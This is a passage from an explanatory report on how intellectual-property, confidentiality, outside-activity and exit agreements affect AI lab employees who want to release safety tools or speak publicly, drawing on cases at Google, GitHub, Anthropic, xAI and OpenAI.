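That committee is the Invention Assignment Review Committee, or IARC, which decides whether Google will waive its copyright in an employee's project. Full-time employees in good standing can apply. Google suggests this route for side businesses, projects that someone else will own, and code the employee does not plan to open-source. It considers the route overkill for most other projects because an open-source licence already allows so many uses. VentureBeat noted that a waiver does not include patent rights.

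Projects from before the job can need a waiver too. If the engineer had started her library on a personal GitHub account before joining Google, she could still change its licence and accept code from strangers. If she wanted to keep writing code for it herself, Google would advise her to use the patching route, which requires the project to have an open-source licence. She would need IARC's permission to write new code independently of Google.

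Hector Martin, a former Google engineer, complained publicly about this system in 2019. Business Insider's *Google can claim rights over code that its employees write* reported that he had applied to IARC for two projects he was already working on: AsbestOS, which starts Linux on a PlayStation 3, and usbmuxd, which lets people sync iPhones over USB. The committee approved AsbestOS but rejected usbmuxd without giving a reason, even though Martin was its original author and maintainer.

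Martin also objected to asking permission for the small fixes he sent to dozens of projects. He admitted that he had not been asking, and said that Google eventually banned him from IARC and the open-source process. He then reread his contract and concluded that he could contribute freely if he used his own equipment, worked outside working hours, and wrote code that did not result from his job. These conditions resemble those in section 2870, but they omit the one that causes the most trouble, which is that the project must not relate to the employer's business.

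Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist, waited longer for a decision. He had run an open-source project called Elemental for years and told a recruiter that losing the rights to it would be a dealbreaker. He says he received a verbal assurance, but the offer he signed did not confirm it. IARC's review then took a year, during which he stopped maintaining the project because he did not know who would own his work. He said the process "honestly killed the project." In the end he could keep the copyright, while Google kept the right to patent the work.

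Google responded that it wanted to support personal projects that did not create a conflict of interest, and that it had set up IARC to waive rights it had no interest in. The former employees' accounts are few and years old, so they do not show how often IARC refuses or how long it takes now. The current exemption for patches seems to answer much of Martin's complaint about small fixes. But the year Poulson described is far longer than the week or less that Google estimates for an ordinary release. An employee who mainly wants others to use her safety tool is probably better off letting Google keep the copyright.

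### GitHub's alternative

A company can also write its contracts so that fewer side projects need a waiver. GitHub did this with its staff agreement, the *Balanced Employee Intellectual Property Agreement*, which it published in 2017 for other employers to copy. Under version 2.0, the company owns what employees create within the scope of their job, at any hour and on any equipment. Employees own everything else, even if they made it on a company computer.

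If a project relates to the company's business or to its actual or "demonstrably anticipated" research, the employee owns the project, but the company receives a permanent, free licence to use and change it however it likes. GitHub explained in *Inspired by Open Source* (2020) that it had borrowed the idea from open-source licences, which let many people use the same code without any of them having exclusive rights.

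Under such a contract, the training engineer would have a good chance of owning her library, because she could argue that testing models for deception is outside her job. Using the company laptop would not hurt her claim under the contract, although it would lose her the protection of section 2870. Her employer could use the library in its own testing, and so could its competitors if she released it. The company seems to give up little by allowing this for a safety tool, though it might reasonably object if the project were a faster way to train models.

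The agreement would give much less protection to a colleague whose job is to write safety evaluations, since the company could argue that an evaluation written on a weekend was within the scope of that job. The agreement also covers only ownership, so neither employee could use it to justify publishing secrets. GitHub removed the confidentiality terms from version 2.0 because companies usually have separate confidentiality policies.

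GitLab, another code-hosting company, followed GitHub's example and revised its agreement in December 2017. GitLab (2017) had polled developers on Twitter and found that 85% had a side project and 44% had worried about who owned it. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, but a Linux Foundation and Harvard study, which GitHub cited in 2020, found that 30% of developers understood that they needed their employer's permission to contribute to open source in their free time, while 45% understood that they did not.

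Like Google, GitHub and GitLab publish their terms. But neither is a leading developer of AI models, and we can learn little from their agreements about what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic have to do.

### Rebuilding a tool after leaving

Neel Nanda used to work on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models as they run. After leaving, he tried to do independent research and became frustrated with the available open-source tools. He wrote in the documentation page *Transformer Lens* that there was good software for training and running models but very little for analyzing their internals, so he built a library called TransformerLens.

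TransformerLens loads a model whose weights are public, such as GPT-2, and gives the researcher access to its activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The researcher can record, change or remove these numbers while the model is running. For example, she might set one component's output to zero and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the component probably helped to produce the original answer.

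Nanda said that Anthropic's internal tool Garcon heavily influenced the library's core features. Anthropic had described Garcon publicly on 22 December 2021. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained in *Garcon* that small models fit in an ordinary programming notebook, but large ones have to run across many chips, which makes their activations hard to reach. Garcon runs the model on a server and names points inside it. A researcher attaches a short function to one of these "probe points" to save or replace the numbers there.

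The article included short code examples but not the full program, which was around 1,000 lines long and relied heavily on Anthropic's other software. Elhage and colleagues thought the general approach mattered more than the details, and they invited people at other labs who wanted to build something similar to get in touch. Nanda, a co-author, could therefore point to a public description of the interface that inspired him.

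That description would have helped him if anyone had objected. Copyright does not cover a program's method, so another programmer can write new code that does the same thing. Copying Garcon's source code would have required Anthropic's permission, even with a few variables renamed. Interfaces are a harder case, because a program may need to reuse some of the original wording to work the same way. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines from the Java programming interface was fair use, but did not decide whether copyright covered those lines.

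Secrecy law gives a similar result, because Anthropic could hardly claim Garcon's interface as a secret after publishing it. It could still have claimed unpublished parts of the code or the design of its models. A patent on the method could also have been an obstacle, but Nanda does not mention one in his account.

Without the article, rebuilding Garcon would have been riskier. Confidentiality clauses like xAI's cover "know-how" as well as files, so a former employee can breach the clause by recreating an unpublished design from memory. General skill is often hard to separate from a former employer's know-how. With a public description, both sides can compare the new tool against what was published.

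Nanda blamed the gap he was filling on the state of open-source software, not on his contract. TransformerLens has since grown beyond a one-person project. Bryce Meyer now maintains it, and it can load more than 50 open models, according to the project.

### The kind of copying that gets an engineer sued

xAI's suit against Xuechen Li concerns very different conduct. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that he took its files on 25 July 2025, the same day he received the money from his second sale of xAI shares. It says that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he had done.

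Li signed a termination certificate on his last day, 1 August. xAI's standard form requires departing staff to confirm that they have searched for all company documents and returned them. xAI sued him for breaching the certificate and his original agreement, and for trade secret theft, fraud and violating California's computer access law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, the company also alleges that he changed the password to an important account a week before he authorised xAI to search it.

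Long before any trial, the US District Court for the Northern District of California kept Li out of generative AI work at competitors and temporarily barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone who worked for one. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported his lawyer's concern that complying with parts of the order could incriminate him in a potential criminal case. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

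heise online's *AI secrets* reported in June 2026 that the suit against Li was still running. xAI has done worse against OpenAI itself. When Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for the second time, she did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again, as Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI has since asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

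OpenAI's success does not help Li much. According to Beck Reed Riden, possessing a trade secret is not by itself misappropriation in California, and xAI had to show that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed or used one. xAI's complaint described what its former employees had done before joining OpenAI, but not what OpenAI had done. But Li is accused of taking the files himself. His contract also required him to return all confidential material, so keeping it could be a breach even if he never used it.

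The same would apply to a researcher who took her employer's evaluation code home to release a safer version of it. Her motives might make a judge more sympathetic, but the contract would still require her to return the files. It is safer to take nothing from the employer, start a new repository after the last day of work, and note which public paper each borrowed idea came from.

### When the company releases the tool

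Anthropic itself released a set of interpretability tools on 29 May 2025. The tools produce attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an output. Anthropic had published the method in March as part of its research on Claude, and the tools let outsiders use it on open models. They could share the graphs and change a model's internal features to test whether their explanation of an output was right.

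Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as members of the Anthropic Fellows programme, which pays outside researchers to work on AI safety with mentors from the company. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, and a partner organisation, Decode Research, which put the graphs on its public website, Neuronpedia. The announcement describes using the tools on two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

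Under this arrangement, the people doing the work do not have to guess which ideas they may use, and they can ask the method's inventors for help when something breaks. The company also has a reason to cooperate, since other researchers may improve the tools and find things it missed. But the arrangement works only for projects the company wants published. A researcher whose tool mostly shows that her employer's models are unsafe may find it harder to get a mentor and a launch announcement.

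### Choosing a route

| Route | Speed | Control | What stays unpublished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's side project at Google | Typically under a week, by Google's estimate; one copyright waiver took a year | Google approves the release and usually keeps the copyright | Confidential information and any project Google refuses |
| New tool after leaving, such as TransformerLens | No approval from the old employer, but the author has to write the code afresh | The author chooses the features, licence and release date | The old employer's code, private models and secret methods |
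| Company release, such as Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools | The company sets the timetable; here, about two months after it published the method | The company decides what to release | The company's own model weights and whatever else it holds back |

Asking permission looks like the best option for a Google employee who wants to release a routine tool. It takes her little time, and the licence lets her keep working on the code if she later resigns. Leaving makes more sense for someone who wants to choose her own research agenda, or whose employer has already refused. If she resigned just to publish a single library, she would give up her job to avoid asking a manager for approval, and the confidentiality clause would still bind her.

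All three routes work better for releasing tools than for releasing findings. TransformerLens and the circuit-tracing library work on open models, so an outsider cannot use them to study the internals of Claude or Gemini. An employee with access to those models could, but the results would be confidential even if the tool were public. At Google, approval to release code does not cover a paper about results obtained with that code, which has to go through a separate review.

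An employee who cannot get permission to release a tool could ask to publish a description of how it works. The company would keep its code and models, and might find a short article easier to approve. Anthropic published only a short article about Garcon, which gave Nanda a public design to build on after he left.

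## Work outside the job: Alexander Turner at Google DeepMind

Staff also do independent safety work that involves no software, such as mentoring students or drafting policy. In March 2026 Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for limiting military uses of Google's AI. He resigned after Google signed a Pentagon contract without those limits. An employee considering similar work has to consider the company's outside-activity policy and the duty of loyalty it is based on.

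### What needs approval

Outside-activity policies are mostly about conflicts of interest. Alphabet's *Code of Conduct* defines a conflict as a business situation in which divided loyalties could lead someone to seek a "personal benefit" for themselves or people close to them in a way that harms the company or its users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tells staff at its subsidiaries to follow their own employer's code, so Google's code matters more for Turner.

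Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, uses the same test. Staff should avoid jobs, advisory roles and board seats with competitors or business partners if the role could influence their judgement in a way that harms Google. They should tell their manager before joining an outside company's board and may not start a competing business. The public code does not generally require approval for unpaid work, but it refers staff to internal policies that may be stricter.

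Meta (2026) asks for much more. It tells employees not to decide for themselves whether an outside activity creates a conflict, because its business is so broad and changes so often. Activities that may need approval include:

- outside jobs, consulting and advising
- teaching or research
- a seat on any organisation's board or advisory board, including a non-profit's
- running for political office or holding it
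- writing a book, blog or article about working in tech

Employees have to wait while Meta considers the request. An employee invited to give an interview about AI may need to file a separate request, and Meta then considers whether the interview has "business value to Meta". Meta would probably see no such value in an interview where a researcher wanted to say that it tests its models too little.

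The other companies publish less. Microsoft tells staff in its *Trust Code* to make sure that outside work does not harm the company's business interests or break any agreement they have signed, but it keeps the detailed policy internal. OpenAI (2026) lists "undisclosed activities" as an example of misconduct in its policy on raising concerns, but does not explain which activities staff must disclose. Anthropic does not seem to publish its rules, though it will need a public code of conduct if it lists its shares on a US stock exchange.

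### The duty of loyalty

Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty even if no policy mentions it. They must not act against the employer's interests while they work there, especially by competing with it. English law has a similar duty of fidelity. California lets people compete with a former employer, but not a current one. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), two employees had promised not to compete with their company while they worked there, but ran a rival business. A California appeals court rejected their argument that section 16600, the state's ban on non-compete clauses, made the promise void.

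Anthony Levandowski's career at Google shows what the rules are chiefly meant to stop. He was a leading engineer on its self-driving cars, and in 2011 Google bought two companies he had founded on the side, 510 Systems and Anthony's Robots. Google later alleged that he was secretly involved with Odin Wave and its successor, Tyto LiDAR, which worked on laser sensors like the ones he was developing at Google. Google said he denied owning any of Odin Wave when colleagues asked, and later helped evaluate Tyto as a possible purchase without mentioning his connection to it.

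Levandowski left in January 2016 and co-founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought within months. Google began arbitration against him that October over the side companies and the recruitment of its staff. The arbitrators found that he had competed unfairly and broken his contract. In March 2020 a San Francisco court confirmed an award of $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy the same day. In a separate criminal case, he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and President Trump later pardoned him.

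A safety researcher who drafts a policy proposal has no rival product and usually no money at stake, but courts have sometimes treated criticism as disloyal too. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the court held that federal labour law did not protect the technicians.

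### Turner's campaign inside Google

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner traces his campaign to January 2026, when Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In February he contacted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. At Dean's suggestion, he emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, giving his name and job title. None replied.

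The Pentagon was meanwhile pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In a DeepMind discussion channel, Turner urged Google to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he contacted them privately about a petition. About 250 staff signed it, asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the same red lines. Turner told signatories not to share the petition outside Google, but the *New York Times* reported on it.

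He then wrote the 25-page framework, which proposed that the company's AI not go into systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. It also proposed that the AI not turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. A seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist would advise on contracts, and all AI staff would learn from a yearly report whether leaders had overruled the body. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the framework.

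Turner had lunch with Dean in March and proposed that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Turner says he never received their assessment.

In late April the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted a post in which Turner called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Axios still described him as a DeepMind scientist, so he seems to have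 criticised the deal publicly before he left. Google says it has the same red lines as OpenAI, which rule out using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work, and Fortune (2026) reported about a thousand signatures by early May. Its source, another DeepMind researcher, asked for anonymity to speak freely.

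Turner resigned over the deal. His resignation was public by mid-July, when the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) appeared. He has since posted a generic version of the framework on his own website, for any company that sells both cloud services and AI.

### What his account leaves open

Turner says he avoided the press during the internal campaign, even off the record, because he wanted to bring about change from the inside and do right by people like Dean. He also chose not to quote private conversations without permission, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of them. He does not say that his contract caused this caution.

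Turner does not say whether he sought approval for the framework, whether Google reviewed the generic version, or whether he had promised not to criticise the company, which is a disputed subject at DeepMind. Writing the framework on vacation days would not by itself make it his, because California's exception does not cover work related to the employer's business. The generic version carries less risk of revealing confidential information because it refers only to "The Company".

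Nothing in Google's public code of conduct clearly forbade what Turner did. He was not working for a competitor, and he expected no personal credit even if Google adopted the framework. But this would not necessarily have protected his job. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Turner considered sit-ins and rejected them because he thought they would not work.

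### A court brief for a competitor

Turner's campaign also reached court on 9 March, when staff of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to the case) supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's label. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean was one of them. Turner says that the non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief and that he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind.

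The signatories acted in their personal capacities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers* (2026). This made clear that they did not speak for their employers, as Google's code requires. They were still helping a direct competitor, but they argued that the whole industry would suffer. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, quoted their warning about "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Turner also told Google's lawyers that the government could threaten Google with the same label next. He urged them to file a brief for the company, but Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

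Google may have lost some goodwill because of the brief. The *New York Times* reported that it added to Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company. Turner was pleased, but a manager could reasonably see this as harm to the business. Dean has since left Google. A later comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, another version of Turner's essay, leaves open whether Dean left because of the Pentagon deal.

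### Mentoring outside researchers

Lab staff can do other outside work much more easily. MATS, an AI safety research programme, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, including employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Turner and Neel Nanda, also at Google DeepMind, have both mentored there. Employers have reason to allow this because they can recruit from the programme, and the projects typically lead to public papers that their teams can use.

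Ownership of the results depends on who contributed what and on the agreements each person signed. The mentor's company does not employ the MATS researcher, so it has no automatic claim to what she writes. But the mentor's invention assignment clause probably covers his own contribution, because safety research relates to the company's business. If he only gives advice, he normally gets no copyright in the paper or code. If he writes some of the code, his employer may own that part, and if he helps conceive a patentable method, it could claim a share of the patent.

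A mentor should agree with his employer on ownership and publication before the project starts, and keep unpublished company results out of it. At Meta he would probably need approval anyway, because research engagements are on its list of outside activities that require it.

### California's protection for off-duty conduct and politics

On its face, California law protects almost anything lawful that employees do in their free time. Section 96(k) of the Labor Code lets the state's Labor Commissioner take up claims for wages lost because an employer punished "lawful conduct occurring during nonworking hours away from the employer's premises". Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for such conduct. Since 2024, it has presumed retaliation if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the conduct, though the employer can rebut this.

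The courts have read section 96(k) narrowly. In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance* (2003), a sales manager lost his job over a relationship with a member of the sales force. A California appeals court held that the section created no new rights and only let the commissioner enforce constitutional rights that employees already had. This reading offers little protection for a critical essay because, as another appeals court noted in *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice* (2004), the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers.

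Political activity has stronger protection. Section 1101 forbids company rules that prevent employees from taking part in politics or try to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers from threatening to fire employees to influence those activities. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that "political activity" goes beyond party politics and includes promoting a cause. The court gave participation in litigation as an example. That would help anyone whose employer punished them for signing the Anthropic brief.

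Donations are an even clearer case. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political fund that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules. The fund opposes a network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of the seven, research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000. OpenAI says Brockman, too, donated in a personal capacity. Under sections 1101 and 1102, the company could not threaten to fire the employees to make them stop donating.

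An employer can still act on a real conflict with the job. David Couch, a financial adviser at Morgan Stanley, won a seat on a county board in California, and the firm would not let him do both jobs. He sued under these sections and lost, because the firm had objected to the conflict between the two roles, not to his politics. A federal appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2016. Meta could probably defend its rule requiring approval for political office on the same ground, provided it did not favour candidates whose views it liked.

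The statutes also do not protect an employee who reveals confidential information or campaigns during working hours. An essay that argues for an AI safety bill, uses public facts and appears on the author's own website is therefore easier to defend than one that only attacks the employer's products.

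## OpenAI's exit agreements

Turner published a long criticism of Google after he resigned. For years, people who left OpenAI could not safely do the same. The company told them they would lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement that barred them from disparaging it. In May 2024 the news site Vox published the documents, and within days OpenAI withdrew the threat and most of the bans on criticism.

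### How the documents worked together

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share in the company's future profits. Employees held the units through a management company with a stake in Aestas, a company OpenAI controlled. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

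Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company. If they did not, they lost all their units, including vested ones, and had to return any payments they had received on the units since leaving.

OpenAI also had a broader power to cancel units. It could remove a holder for cause, or if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests. It could then reduce their units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Leaving the job was not by itself grounds for this.

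Even a former employee who kept her units could not transfer them without OpenAI's consent. The main way to sell was a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers, and OpenAI decided which holders could take part.

OpenAI sent people who resigned in 2024 a contract called a General Release and a letter that repeated the 60-day rule. The release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. According to Vox, when an employee asked for another week to review it, OpenAI insisted on the deadline in an email.

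A release of claims usually means giving up the right to sue over past events. OpenAI's release did this, including for claims about whistleblowing, but it also barred signatories from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause made exceptions for rights under federal labour law and for complying with the law or an official order. It had no end date, so it lasted for life.

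Employees also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people told someone else. Colleagues considering resigning therefore had little chance of learning what they would have to sign.

A former employee who signed and then broke these promises could still lose the equity, and OpenAI could also seek damages and an injunction. Disputes went to arbitration in San Francisco, where each side paid half the costs and the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees.

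The clause may not have covered fair criticism. Beth Barnes, who led research at the AI evaluator METR, had signed a release when she left OpenAI. In a comment on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had assumed the release did not cover reasonable or factual criticism. The phrase "reasonably calculated to harm" gives her reading some support, but the clause had no exception for true statements, and "derogatory" is a broad word. A critic who relied on Barnes's reading would have risked losing her equity if an arbitrator disagreed.

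### Why a threat to vested equity differs from severance

Companies often offer departing staff severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise them. A researcher with $1 million in vested equity who turns down a $50,000 offer of this kind still keeps her equity. Under OpenAI's terms, she would lose the equity by refusing and get nothing new by signing, because the only payment listed in the release was the equity she had already earned.

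Severance also costs the company money, so the company has a reason to pay for silence only when it is valuable. Threatening vested equity costs the company nothing if the employee signs, so it can do this to everyone who leaves, including people with no complaints.

The difference matters in contract law too, because a promise normally binds someone only if they get something in return. One commenter on the forum thread *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that the ban on criticism was "completely unenforceable" for this reason, and because staff had no fair warning of it. The commenter relied on press reports and general principles, and had not researched California law.

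The 2023 agreement mentioned only a release of claims, so an employee who read all of it could reasonably have expected to give up the right to sue, but not to promise lifelong silence. OpenAI could have argued that staff accepted the condition when they accepted the units, and its lawyers would surely have stressed that the agreement let the company decide what form of release was acceptable. Barnes said she later received legal advice that the whole release was unlikely to be enforceable.

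This probably came too late to help most people. A former employee with a week to decide and most of her savings in units could not wait for a court to rule on whether the threat was lawful.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement. He told colleagues he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to give up all of it (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, *New York Times*).

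Because Kokotajlo had not signed the release, he had not promised to keep it secret. Vox described its terms on 17 May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's central finding that former staff could not criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI Fallout* doubted that such a sacrifice achieved much, arguing that even Kokotajlo had been able to share little about AI safety that the world needed to know, and that most criticism of OpenAI now concerned the agreements themselves. That is partly fair, but refusing to sign did not free him from the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined. The agreements were also important news, since they affected hundreds of people who could not discuss them.

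### Sam Altman's apology and the signatures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have.

Four days later Vox published the documents. Altman had signed the 2023 agreement that contained the 60-day rule. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter, and the release carried the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

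Altman's signature is weaker evidence than that, because a chief executive may sign a long agreement without reading every clause. The sections of the 2023 agreement that threatened equity did not mention criticism, but they stated the threat plainly, so Altman had formally approved the provision he said he did not know about. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

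Vox also found that OpenAI had a second way to apply pressure. After one former employee refused the first version of the release and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he would not be able to take part in future tender offers. OpenAI could then have said truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity, even though he might never be able to sell his units.

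### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI told former staff on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo's units were safe. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such clauses are most likely when senior people negotiate their own exit terms, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed critics bound.

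OpenAI's emails to individuals varied. In some, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. That recipient, who had left before staff received equity, realised that the duty of confidentiality might still forbid mentioning the non-disparagement clause. The recipient asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the clause, and the company agreed.

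*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former staff who were not bound announce it, so that outsiders would know who was free to speak. By the authors' count, more than 500 people might have signed, and only five had publicly reported being released when the post appeared. The list of former staff included people who now worked on AI policy or safety testing, some of them in government. Others may have been released without saying so, because many people would rather avoid a public controversy. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also objected that the authors had read part of the release too broadly, taking a ban on interfering with the company's business relationships to cover anything that might harm its finances.

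Barnes was also unsure whether OpenAI's email to her was enough, because the release allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. An arbitrator would probably not let the company punish someone for relying on its written promise, but a signed document would have been safer.

OpenAI's promise about share sales was weaker than its promise about cancellation. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This statement did not clearly rule out excluding someone from sales for refusing to sign an exit agreement.

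Former employees also remained bound by a duty of confidentiality. The release kept the agreement each person had signed on joining in full force, and OpenAI did not withdraw that agreement, so they still could not disclose internal test results.

Barnes thought confidentiality had always been the larger obstacle, since it already covered anything she had seen inside the company. She also pointed to informal pressure, which releasing people from a contract does not remove. A company could become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there.

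### Anthropic's statement about its own terms

The affair led people to ask about other companies. In the 2024 thread mentioned earlier, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included such clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June.

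According to McCandlish, anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic was free to say so, and the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's earlier terms were much milder than OpenAI's because nobody risked losing pay they had already earned. But OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses entirely, while a former Anthropic employee who wanted to criticise something other than safety might still have needed to ask for a release.

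### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

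The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Do not ban criticism about risks, and do not punish it by interfering with vested pay.
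2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise such concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let employees decide when internal channels had failed. The signatories agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Until such a process existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. A company could fairly object that an employee might misjudge the danger of publishing.

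Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. But the signatories were complaining that their contracts stopped them from giving details, so their vagueness is weak evidence that they had nothing to report. The lack of detail also left readers with little to check.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Hilton gave it credit for dropping the ban on criticism but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

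### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor protection law. On 1 July 2024, they wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to ask for a swift investigation. The letter became public on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had received it from whistleblowers, also gave a copy to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

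The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. A company breaks the rule if it threatens to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a person. The wording of a contract can also break the rule because, as Legal Dive explained, the SEC does not require proof that the company ever used it against anyone. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for barring staff from disclosing confidential information without making an exception for reports to the agency.

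The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They also said that OpenAI made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). These awards are a share of the penalties the SEC collects, and they encourage people to come forward despite the risk to their careers.

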